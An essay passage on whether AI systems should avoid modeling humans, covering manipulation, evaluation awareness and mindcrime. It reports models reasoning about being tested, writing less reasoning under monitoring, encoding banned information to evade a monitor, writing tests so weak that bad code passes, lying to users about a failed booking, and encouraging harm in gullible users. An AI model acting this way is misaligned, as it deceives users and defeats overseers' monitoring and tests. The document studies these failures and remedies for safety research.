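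OpenAI had a harmless version of this bug while training GPT-2, an early language model, to write text that human raters liked. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues describe it in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). A code change reversed the sign of the reward, so training favored the text that raters would like least. The bug also reversed the sign of a penalty for straying from ordinary language, which kept the text fluent when it would normally have become gibberish. The raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep at the time and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

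The reward could push the model toward such text only because the reward contained information about what the raters would reject. The same mistake in a program rewarded for compressing files would have produced large files.

The argument covers only the worst outcomes. An AI that knows too little about people can harm them without any bug, by ignoring something they need. The argument also applies in part to a behaviorist genie. A sign error could make the genie harm people using even its approved knowledge, such as the temperatures at which they get burned, though it would have much less of such knowledge to misuse. Kumar and Garrabrant also worried that outsiders could threaten whatever human values an AI had learned to care about.

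### Telling legitimate modeling from manipulation

*Thoughts on Human Models* places human modeling "very close to human manipulation in design space". This could mean that a small error would turn an AI that models people into one that manipulates them. In a 2021 conversation with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, Garrabrant explained the closeness differently. He was more concerned that someone observing the AI's internal workings could hardly tell whether it was modeling people or manipulating them, though he still thought such a change might happen.

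Suppose the transit AI predicts that the reviewer will check the downtown stations first. It could use this prediction to put the downtown figures at the front of the report, where she wants them, or to put a bad compromise in the suburbs, where she may not look. A probe that detects the prediction in the AI's internal activity would find it in both cases.

Garrabrant thought that with twenty years of serious effort, overseers might be able to tell an AI thinking superintelligent thoughts about physics from one thinking about people. He saw no hope of telling an AI that models people for legitimate reasons from one that is trying to manipulate them. He therefore wanted to rule out modeling people at all, so that overseers would not have to judge why an AI was modeling them. He warned that mutual information is only a rough guide to what overseers should look for, and that the right concept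 may not exist yet.

A behaviorist genie loses part of this advantage, because its overseers have to distinguish approved models of people from unapproved ones. That is harder than looking for any thought about people, but it should still be easier than reading the AI's intentions.

### Shah's reply

Shah agreed that manipulation is harder to detect in an AI that models people, but he was much more optimistic about oversight. He also thought the amount of human modeling depends mainly on the task. A sales or marketing system has to learn a great deal about people however developers train it, while a physics system needs to learn little, even if people supply all the feedback. The physics system would still need some information about human preferences to do anything people like. Shah therefore favored steering AI toward physics and engineering, but he saw no reason to give up human feedback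 as well.

An AI can receive feedback on its results or on its reasoning. A physics AI can learn from results alone, for instance from whether its predicted melting points were correct. But then nothing shapes how it reaches its answers, and it may reason in ways that nobody understands or wants. Feedback on its reasoning could make it safer by preventing this. However, nobody knows a neat rule for judging reasoning without relying on human judgment, so such feedback also reveals what the AI's overseers find clear, suspicious or persuasive.

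Shah agreed that this was a drawback, which he had not appreciated before the conversation. He guessed that feedback on reasoning might multiply a physics system's information about people by ten, but add only about 1% to a sales system's. He said he had made up the first figure, and the second was just as rough. If the feedback adds the same amount in both cases, the guesses imply that the sales task provides 900 times as much information about people as the physics task, and that nine tenths of what the physics system knows about people comes from its overseers' feedback. A behaviorist genie that designs alloys would be like the physics system, so feedback on its reasoning could supply most of the knowledge about people that its designers wanted to keep out.

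Garrabrant hoped to reduce this leak by having overseers follow procedures so strict that well-intentioned aliens could do the job instead. The AI would then learn mostly about the procedures. It's unclear whether anyone could write procedures that work.

Shah's second objection concerned very capable systems. He mostly accepted that a system somewhat smarter than people couldn't successfully betray them if it knew nothing about them. But he thought a far more capable one might seek more resources, study the world to get them, and quickly learn enough about people to betray them. If such a system had been given good feedback on its reasoning, developers could at least hope that it really was trying to help. Garrabrant replied that he didn't want to rely on systems without human models forever.

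Garrabrant regarded the dangers of unsupervised reasoning and of human modeling as different in kind, and wanted work on both because no existing plan satisfied him. Shah thought the route through oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work as the alternative. Their disagreement depends largely on whether people can read an AI's reasoning well enough to correct it. If they can, there is a strong case for Shah's preference, because oversight would catch manipulation as well as other faults. Otherwise, the feedback teaches the AI about its judges without making it much safer.

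### What models do when someone tests them

Current language models reason about their judges. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models before release. In 96% of runs in one such test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it.

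Given the 96% figure, developers can't assume the model will mistake a test for real use. But the model may not have concluded each time that it was in a test, and may not have acted differently when it did. Noticing a test also doesn't require modeling anyone's mind, since even a behaviorist genie could learn that tasks with tidy data about invented cities are usually scored.

Such reasoning can emerge without any training on safety tests. OpenAI examined a stage in the training of its o3 model that aimed only at capabilities. Over that stage, the share of runs on conduct tests in which the model mentioned that it might be being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. Later training reduced reasoning about graders and oversight in some tests. In one test, which gave the model an incentive to falsify a log, the share of runs with such reasoning fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and the share with misconduct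 fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not tell whether the model had adopted better motives or had just stopped writing these thoughts down.

It is harder to establish how much a model's behavior changes when it is aware of a test. The LessWrong author cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Evidence from inside the model linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic said little or nothing about whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

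*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of a task designed to tempt it. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. An auditor who announced the test this way would have underestimated the problem by a factor of about five. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The author chose the added line because it was the most telling prompt change in earlier experiments, and called the work very tentative, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other tasks.

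Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, came closer to the mechanism in the transit argument. They studied agents that meet a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's objective changed its success rate substantially, with correct and incorrect objectives moving the rate in opposite directions. This fits the result for Fable 5.2, since the added line specified that behavior was being tested. An AI seems to need some idea of what its judges want before it can fit its conduct to them, and a behaviorist genie is supposed to lack that kind of knowledge.

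However, all six models in that study did worse in tests than in comparable real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective. A poor model of the judges can therefore also mislead an audit, in this case by making the AI look less safe than it is.

An AI's belief that it is in a test can also be wrong. In July 2026, during an AISI evaluation of hacking ability, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count bad behavior as important evidence even when the model reasons that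 the situation is simulated.

All these models learned from human writing, so the results can't show how an equally capable AI without human models would behave under audit. They bear more directly on Shah's plan, which needs reasoning that people can read. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved mathematics problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, without writing any working, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. 凤凰网科技 also reports that OpenAI's agents write much less of their reasoning when they know a monitor is watching. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehavior is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that these trends will reverse on their own.

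## Manipulation by systems with no explicit model of people

A program can learn to steer people without a model of them, simply because steering them happened to earn reward. Researchers have produced this effect in simulations since about 2020. The case for a behaviorist genie assumes that an AI needs a model of people to manipulate them, which is true of an AI that plans how to deceive its operator. A ban on human models achieves less if much manipulation can instead be learned through reward without such a model.

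### The parts of manipulation

Researchers don't agree on how to define manipulation by AI. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) trace the competing definitions to four ideas: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its training reward. It has intent if its behavior can be explained as reasoning or planning toward some objective. Its influence is covert to the degree that people don't know how it is trying to change them. On one common account, the influence is harmful if people would have been better off without it.

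Of incentive, intent, covertness and harm, only intent seems to require a model of the person. An incentive exists whenever the training setup lets the system change a person in ways that can raise its reward, even if nothing in the system represents her. Covertness depends on what she knows, and harm on what happens to her. But under one definition of intent that Carroll and colleagues discuss, the system must foresee that its action will cause the result, so it needs at least a crude prediction of how she will react.

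Carroll and colleagues point out that leaving intent out of the definition makes it too broad, because it would then cover a system that misled someone once while trying actions at random. But if training keeps an action because it misleads people, the system will go on misleading them reliably, which is not an accident even though the system never planned it. A genie's designer has to worry about this too, since it leaves the operator no better off than planned manipulation would.

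Covertness is an imperfect sign of manipulation. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) calls it a good proxy but warns that relying on it can backfire. An assistant may even have good reasons to hide things. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) proved that an assistant that fully shares a person's goals must sometimes show her less than it could, because she can learn something more important from its choice of what to show.

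### A program with two averages

Suppose a website shows each visitor the same item ten times. Visitors click item x half the time. They click item y only 30% of the time when they first see it, but seeing it once makes them click it 90% of the time from then on. Ten showings of x produce 5 clicks on average, while ten showings of y produce 0.3 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.4.

A program that gives x to some visitors and y to others, and keeps an average of total clicks for each item, will settle on y. It needs very little data, since with five visitors per item the expected gap of 3.4 clicks is already about four times its standard error. The program stores two averages and nothing about visitors, their habits or their wants. It would choose in the same way if the numbers were the yields of two kinds of wheat.

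The program has every feature of manipulation except intent: it has an incentive to hook visitors, who may not notice what is happening and may be worse off for it. A ban on modeling beliefs and wants would not affect the program, since its two averages are at most a two-entry table of stimulus and response. The stricter rule, which excludes any input the AI controls, would stop it, but only by forbidding it to learn from the effects of its own choices.

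### Early experiments with recommenders

The first experiments were on recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see in news feeds and video apps. Researchers have since turned to language models, but the early experiments isolate the mechanism more cleanly than most later work.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied learners that could improve their scores either by predicting well or by making the world easier to predict. In the simplest test, the learner has no inputs and consists of two numbers, its guesses for two targets that vary randomly around zero. The best guess for each is zero. But whenever the second guess exceeds 0.5, the first target stops varying on the next step. A learner can therefore improve its later score by accepting a worse one now.

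Learners trained the ordinary way, by correcting each guess by its own error, did not exploit this. Krueger and colleagues then trained many learners and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of learners from the best-scoring fifth. In large populations, the survivors often made the sacrifice. A learner that consists of two numbers can't contain a model of what it influences, so selection alone must have produced the behavior.

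That test included no people, not even simulated ones. Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which each article raised readers' interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article came back less often. These effects occurred with any recommender, but selection among 20 recommenders made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, selection increased the change only among those that were more than 60% accurate. The recommenders received each reader's type as input, so they had a little information about people.

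*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes an experiment that gave a learner more freedom to act. The learner made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking either of the others. Showing partisan users an article from the opposing side raised their chance of later clicking their own side's articles, up to a limit of 75%. The learner used Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. Its only inputs were how many articles it had shown from each source and how many of them the user had clicked.

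With left-wing users, the learner used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify their preferences. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked. In the second half, it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrists, whom it could not polarize, articles that matched their preferences. It used the same strategy with users it had not encountered in training. A crude rule that recommended at random for ten rounds and then stuck with the best source earned similar rewards, so the learner manipulated users even though doing so increased its reward little.

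This learner had no explicit user model, but its six counts served as an implicit one, because they indicated which side a user was on and the learner treated the two sides differently. The experiment therefore shows that an AI can tailor manipulation to a person using only a record of her clicks, but not that it can do so without any information about her.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, measured how far such a system can change people's preferences. Their simulated users' tastes changed with what they saw, and users with certain tastes were more predictable and so easier to engage. A recommender that maximized long-run engagement scored 7.49, against 5.71 for one that considered only the next choice. But when the chosen items were judged by users' original tastes, the long-run recommender scored −0.08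 and the other 1.99. The long-run recommender had changed users' tastes so much that its selections had no value by their original ones. It too could see each user's past choices.

Both studies used simulated users with weaknesses built in by the researchers. The results show that learning systems will exploit such weaknesses, but not how common the weaknesses are in real people.

### Language models trained on users' ratings

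Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the question in chat assistants. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, and simulated its users with other language models in conversations of one or two turns. Training made replies that earned a thumbs-up more likely and those that earned a thumbs-down less likely. The model found better-rated replies only through random variation in what it wrote.

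Harmful behavior emerged within a few rounds of training. In one setting, users asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and the users could not see the failure. They tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk users out of the trip. In a setting that resembled therapy, it learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence in users who wanted that encouragement.

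Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement. Background information implied that these users were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to give these users harmful encouragement and behaved properly with the rest, even when the background information did not mention gullibility. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

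This is the most worrying of these results, but also the weakest evidence that manipulation needs no human model. Llama had been trained on a vast amount of human writing before the experiment, and it could detect each user's traits from the conversation. The experiment's training only had to connect Llama's existing model of gullible people to a new way of replying.

The model's intent is also unclear. When Williams and colleagues let it reason before replying, its reasoning nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user, and sometimes openly discussed manipulating users for the users' own benefit. But such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, and the researchers drew no firm conclusion from it.

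The users were all simulated, but *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI agents with hidden incentives measurably shifted real people's beliefs during everyday advice conversations. The experiment shows that AI can change people's beliefs, but not that training a model on people's ratings would teach it to do so.

### Sycophancy since 2025

A milder form of the problem appeared in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI said that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, among other changes, and that together these changes had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. *Position* (2026), which argues for language models that serve people's well-being, attributes failures of this kind to optimizing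 for short-term approval.

Sycophancy is the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes mathematically when training on human preferences makes it worse. More optimization increases sycophancy if sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the highest-scoring answers that the model already gives.

This condition does not always hold. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using three benchmarks for a total of nine comparisons. After the models were trained on example answers, but before preference training, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

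OLMo 3 tended to agree with users from early in its training. On a benchmark of agreement with users' opinions, the model agreed 72% of the time after its first training on general text, 80% after training on example answers, and 82% after preference training. The rate rose to 93.5% after a final stage that rewarded answers a program could check. That stage was not meant to reward winning anyone's approval, so the incentive to please doesn't fully explain the agreement.

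Yang and colleagues' results point to imitation, which Carroll and colleagues also listed as a source of manipulation. A model that learns from flattering text may flatter even if it isn't rewarded for flattery. These results don't contradict OpenAI's explanation, because Yang and colleagues studied training on fixed pairs of better and worse answers, whereas OpenAI had used ratings from its product's users.

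Sycophancy may need only a very crude model of the user. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites work in which a simple statement of opinion reliably triggered it, while a claim to be an expert made almost no difference. A model that reasoned about what its users know should have responded differently to claimed experts. Stated beliefs also mattered in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), where training for warmth raised models' error rates by about 7.6 points on ordinary questions and 11 points when the user stated a belief.

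Whether sycophancy counts as manipulation depends partly on whether people notice it, and many do. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collects comments from users who recognized the flattery. Some stopped chatting with the AI and used it only for practical tasks. One user wrote that lonely people come to accept the flattery, which suggests that noticing it doesn't always protect people from its influence.

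### Remedies that change the incentive

Designers can also change what the AI gains from influencing people without changing what it knows. In the click example, the program's objective determines which item it chooses.

| What the program maximizes | Item x | Item y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks on the first showing | 0.5 | 0.3 | x |
| Clicks over two showings | 1.0 | 1.2 | y |
| Clicks over ten showings | 5.0 | 8.4 | y |
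| Average clicks per showing, over all ten | 0.5 | 0.84 | y |
| Clicks over ten showings, as if y hooked nobody | 5.0 | 3.0 | x |

The simplest remedy is a short horizon. If only the first showing counts, hooking people does not raise a program's score. But the incentive returns with just two showings, and some manipulation, such as flattery, works immediately. A short horizon also ignores good long-term effects, so the program would never recommend a language course that people find dull at first but later value.

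Short horizons can fail in a less obvious way when a program looks only one showing ahead but judges each item by its average clicks per showing. The hooked visitors raise y's average to 84%, so the program also shows y to new visitors. Krueger and colleagues found a similar failure in a game where defecting always earns half a point more now, but cooperating earns a full extra point on the next step. A Q-learner that gave no weight to the future should always have defected, but in three of five runs it cooperated 80–90% of the time. Its current move usually matched its previous one, so the current move got credit for the previous move's reward.

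One attempt to prevent this rotated learners among copies of the environment, so that no learner stayed to benefit from its own earlier actions. This mostly worked in the simple tests but not in the simulated news service. In the experiment on users' changing tastes, the recommender that looked only at the next choice also shifted users' tastes, though less than the long-run recommender did.

Another remedy keeps the long horizon but gives no credit for results the AI gets by changing the person. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) use the term "delicate state" for the part of the world that the AI should not use as a means to its goal. They score each action as if the delicate state had developed as it would under a default action. If the default leaves visitors unhooked, ten showings of y count for only 3.0 clicks, and the program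 chooses x.

To compute that score, the designer must know how the person would have developed otherwise. In the example, the first showings reveal this. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments generally can't reveal it for effects over more than one step, so the designer needs a causal model. With this remedy, the program no longer gains by changing people's tastes, but it may still change them by accident. The remedy assumes that such accidental changes are seldom harmful.

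Penalizing the changes directly has a similar drawback. Carroll and colleagues trained a long-run recommender with a penalty for moving users' tastes away from where they began or from where random recommendations would have led them. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, but the value of the items, judged by users' original tastes, rose from −0.08 to 6.21. In practice the designer would need a model that predicts how tastes change, and a recommender that used a model learned from 7,500 recorded histories did nearly as well. This remedy is awkward for a behaviorist genie because it requires the kind of knowledge the genie is meant to lack.

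*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", avoids the need for such a model by relying on the overseer's foresight. It trains an AI to maximize only the reward for its current step. That reward includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, which must not depend on what actually happens afterward. An overseer who recognized item y as habit-forming would give it a low rating, and later clicks could not offset that rating.

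Farquhar and colleagues tested this on multi-step plans that earn a high reward no single step would earn. In one test, a language model reviewed loan applications by rewriting each one without the applicant's nationality, then deciding from the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more favorably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality missed this. With MONA, the model didn't use nationality and scored about as well as was possible without that information.

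In another experiment, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program itself. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests so easy that bad code passed. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward, but independent tests confirmed that it wrote better programs.

MONA has drawbacks too. An AI trained this way won't learn excellent strategies that its overseer can't appreciate in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, that experts first took for a blunder. MONA also can't prevent manipulation that takes a single step, including sycophancy, because the AI still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of its current step. When the researchers based the approval on simulated outcomes instead of judgment, the loan model went back to hiding nationality.

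A ban on human models could help MONA with this last incentive, since an AI that knows little about its overseer can't easily tailor a step to please her. However, the AI also learns what she approves of from her ratings.

### What a ban on human models would stop

A ban on modeling human minds should work best against deception that has to succeed on the first attempt. Suppose a deception takes five steps, and an AI acting at random gets each step right one time in ten. It will complete the whole sequence about once in 100,000 attempts. If the first four steps earn nothing, an AI learning by trial and error gets no feedback until it completes all five. An AI that knows what the operator believes and wants could work out all five steps in advance, even in a situation nobody has met before.

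A ban should also prevent much of the manipulation that is tailored to particular people. Suppose, as in the therapy experiment, that 2% of users give a harmful reply a thumbs-up and the rest give it a thumbs-down. A model that can't tell the two groups apart earns a thumbs-up for only one harmful reply in fifty, so training will discourage such replies. Williams and colleagues similarly argue that a model usually knows nothing about the individual paid rater who will judge it, so it can use only tactics that work on average across all raters.

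A ban does little against those shared weaknesses. Since no user could see that the booking had failed, lying about it could work on almost anyone. The alloy-designing genie could develop a similar problem if its training rewards it for the operator's approval. If she approves reports more often when the section on metal fatigue is short, training will shorten that section. This can happen even if the genie has no model of her, let alone of her skipping the section. Inspecting its approved models of people would not reveal the problem, because the fault is in how it writes reports.

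A genie that learned from ordinary text could still flatter people if its designers only removed its explicit models of them. A broader ban that also kept the genie from learning from human conversation would leave it with no flattery to copy.

A ban on modeling people could make it harder to avoid misleading them by accident. Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2022), in *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, simulated a robot that cooks in a kitchen before a person uses it. The robot gained nothing by misleading her. But when it considered only its own task, it put the dishes in the nearest cupboard, and she lost time looking for them where they used to be. It also knocked over a "wet floor" sign, and she slipped. They fixed this by having the robot consider what the person might want to do next and what she could see, which a strict ban would forbid.

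A designer who bans human models therefore still has to control what the AI learns from. The alloy genie's training could reward the measured strength of test bars, as long as it never uses the operator's verdicts on the genie's designs.

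## Whether a model of a person can be a person

Even if the alloy genie learned only from test bars and never flattered anyone, it could still commit mindcrime without anyone noticing, by predicting the foundry crew's behavior in too much detail.

### The argument

The argument has three premises.

1. An AI that tries to predict people as accurately as it can will tend to build detailed models of how they think.
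2. Some of those models, while they run, have whatever makes people matter morally.
3. A capable AI would run a very large number of such models and discard them.

The first two premises are enough for some harm, and the third makes it vast.

Yudkowsky supported the first premise with an analogy from astronomy. Early astronomers predicted the planets' positions with cycles and epicycles that looked little like the solar system. Later models made better predictions by simulating a simplified Uranus from moment to moment, and they were so accurate that astronomers could infer Neptune from irregularities in Uranus's orbit. He expected that better predictions of people would likewise come from models that more closely resembled them. An AI searching for the best account of why people argue, want things and talk about their inner experience might end up with a process so much like a mind that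 it was one. If asked whether it was conscious, the process would say yes for much the same reasons that a person does.

Bostrom illustrated the third premise in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* with a hypothetical AI that creates trillions of conscious simulations to study human psychology and then destroys them, as laboratories do with rats. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of notes for a reading group on the book, lists blackmail as another possible motive, in which an AI threatens to mistreat simulated beings.

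A model could be a person without being the same person as its subject. Suppose the genie's model of the engineer has the wrong childhood and a fear of heights that the engineer doesn't have. If running the model creates anyone, it creates someone new, who believes she is the engineer and doesn't know that she is a model. Her suffering would matter as much as any stranger's. An inaccurate model may therefore still be a person, and the models that an AI discards are mostly inaccurate ones.

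### Where such models could come from

Arbital's *Mindcrime* lists four sources. A limit on modeling minds helps with some of them more than others.

| Source | Why an AI might run it | Whether the limit helps |
|---|---|---|
| Models of humans | To predict people, or to work out what they meant | Yes |
| Models of civilizations | To consider alien life, or who might be simulating the AI | Yes |
| Subsystems | The most efficient program for some chore might be aware of itself | No |
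| Self-models | To compare possible new versions of itself | Only if the limit covers the AI's own mind |

Even mundane tasks can involve models of humans. Arbital's example is reading the directions on a toaster oven, where it helps to work out what the writer meant. Models of civilizations are also a security risk, apart from any harm to the beings in them.

The subsystem problem could arise even in a genie that models no one. If the best program for allocating memory happened to be a conscious agent, the genie could contain thousands of such agents. They might not suffer, since an efficient memory allocator may work without pain or pleasure, but they would die whenever the AI replaced them. Self-modeling could also create a person, if an AI that is not a person imagined, in enough detail, a successor that is.

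### Prediction without running anyone

One objection to the first premise is that a predictor doesn't have to run a person to predict one. Suppose the genie wants to know how long a worker will take to pour the metal, and is unsure about 30 independent yes-or-no facts about him. These allow 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible workers. A brute-force predictor would run them all. But if each fact, when true, just adds a fixed number of seconds to the pouring time, the genie can multiply each number of seconds by the fact's probability and add up the results. This gives the same average as running all billion workers, without representing any particular one.

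The shortcut works only because the effects can be added together. But tiredness might slow the worker only if he also distrusts the new procedure and a supervisor is watching. With enough interactions like this, the genie may have to pick specific workers at random from the possibilities, simulate each one and average the results. This is called the Monte Carlo method, and many existing programs use it to make predictions. If the true chance that the worker pours too late is 50%, a thousand runs estimate it with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Halving that error takes four thousand runs, so a genie that can't use the shortcut has a reason to simulate more workers.

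Yudkowsky also doubted that abstraction makes a model safe. A part that the designer labels "abstract" is "still there as a computational token", he wrote, and the whole system of interacting parts may still be sentient. For example, the genie might store the worker's mood as a probability but still compute, step by step, how he notices the supervisor, remembers last week's accident and decides to slow down. Arbital adds that a simulation almost certainly doesn't have to include every neuron to be a mind, so the detailed parts could be enough.

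This reply shows that an abstract model isn't guaranteed to be safe, but it gives no reason to think that a sum of 30 numbers is a person. The better argument for the first premise is that, with unlimited computing power, the most accurate model of a person would almost certainly involve simulating many possible versions of that person. Nobody knows how close a real AI would come to this limit. Centaur, a language model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments, suggests that a predictor can do well without simulating brains, although nobody knows exactly what it computes instead. The premise is therefore strong for an AI with unlimited computing power but only plausible for one with limited computing power.

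### What theories of consciousness imply

Functionalists hold that whether a system has a mind depends on how it processes information, not on what it is made of. Bostrom and Shulman take this view in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023). They hold that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious, and that some AIs with very different designs could be too. They also think a significant degree of consciousness requires significant computation, which would rule it out in very small models.

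The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program can't be enough for a mind. Someone who knows no Chinese, he said, could answer questions in Chinese by following a rulebook and still not understand a word. He added that a simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. A common reply is that some simulations do produce the real thing, since a simulated calculation gives a real answer. Much of the dispute is about whether a mind is more like a rainstorm or a calculation in this respect.

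Others tie consciousness to life. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (Shanahan, 2024) quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who traces all our experience to our nature as "self-sustaining living machines that care about their own persistence". A model of the engineer that the genie starts and stops does nothing to keep itself alive, so on Seth's view it is probably not a person, however well it predicts her.

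According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a physical system affect one another as a whole. The theory applies to the causal structure of the hardware, so an ordinary computer might have almost no consciousness even while running a perfect brain emulation, and a different machine running the same emulation might have a great deal. Bostrom and Shulman reject the theory because it allows a system to be highly conscious or hardly conscious regardless of its psychological functions. If the theory is right, a designer should prevent mindcrime by choosing suitable hardware, and inspecting the genie's programs would do little to help.

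Following Wittgenstein, Shanahan holds that words such as "conscious" get their meaning from our shared life with other embodied creatures, and he doesn't think there is a hidden fact to discover about whether a strange entity is conscious. Such an entity becomes a candidate for consciousness only if people could, at least in principle, encounter it in a shared world. He imagines an alien cube that turns out to contain a simulated world with an agent moving around inside. Engineers could make an encounter possible by adding an object to that world and controlling it from outside. By the same reasoning, a simulated worker in a simulated foundry could be a candidate, but a forecast of his pouring time could not.

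Settling whether functionalism or biology is right might not settle whether a model of a person matters morally. *On Birch's "AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto"* argues that the usual debate between the two distracts from many other views worth considering. Moral status may also not require consciousness. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* cites the philosopher Shelly Kagan on the moral status of AIs that act as agents but are not conscious. If having aims of its own can give a model moral status, the model could matter even if Searle and Seth are right about consciousness.

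### How large the harm could be

An AI could run many models of the same living person. Suppose the genie predicts the behavior of a crew of 50 by running 1,000 detailed models of each worker every minute, or 72 million models a day. If each model covers ten seconds of a worker's life, together they have as much experience as about 8,300 people have in a day. If switching off each model is a death, the genie kills more people in a day than most wars killed in total. If only the quality of experience matters, the moral judgment depends largely on whether the models are pouring metal or reacting to a simulated accident.

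Running the same model a second time may still cause harm. Bostrom and Shulman hold that, other things being equal, two runs of a program produce twice as much conscious experience as one.

Arbital warns that the total harm could far exceed the Holocaust or any other human tragedy so far, though it would leave humanity's future intact. Some people tolerate the risk for that last reason. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* would call an AI a qualified success if it committed mindcrime only until it was mature enough to see that this was wrong. Preventing mindcrime might delay the project, and someone else might then build a worse AI first.

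In comments on Arbital's page, Christiano questioned whether a capable AI would do any of this. An AI with even a primitive understanding of what people value should recognize that they would object to the worst cases, and it could ask about the marginal ones. He thought an AI that could overpower humanity but couldn't work this out would be catastrophic for other reasons. Yudkowsky answered that the AI needs a deep understanding of people to learn which computations they would count as persons, and that it might commit a great deal of mindcrime while acquiring that understanding. Asking it to predict what we would conclude after a thousand years of thinking about consciousness seems an especially bad idea.

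Christiano is persuasive about obvious cases, since an AI doesn't need much philosophy to know that it should ask before emulating someone's whole brain. Yudkowsky's problem remains for models that people wouldn't know how to classify.

### From a voter forecast to a brain emulation

A polling firm predicts that a 62-year-old who voted in the last four elections has a 90% chance of voting in the next. Its program multiplies a few facts about the voter by weights and adds the results, and hardly anyone would call that program a person. Weather services make some forecasts by running a detailed simulation of the atmosphere dozens of times, each from a slightly different starting point. A voter forecast made this way might give the same 90%, but it would require running dozens of detailed simulations of the voter.

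A whole-brain emulation, at the other extreme, copies the structure of a particular brain and runs it on a computer. Bostrom and Shulman hold that a good enough emulation is conscious, while Searle and Seth hold that it is not. Under integrated information theory, the answer depends on the computer running it. The theories disagree most sharply about this case, and trying to predict a person perfectly leads to it.

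It is harder to say whether a novelist's character is a person. *Mental Models Of People Can Be People* describes a past practice of giving characters something like emotions and beliefs and then letting them decide what to do. The characters had only sketchy senses and skipped whatever happened between scenes, but the essay argues that neither gap disqualifies them. A human who received only abstract information about the world would still be a person, and so would a simulated human whose simulation sometimes jumped forward. The essay finds no other missing feature, so it concludes that detailed characters are probably moral patients and reports a decision to stop creating them. This reasoning is weaker than it looks, because a character that lacks all of these features might not be a person, even if a person could lack any one of them.

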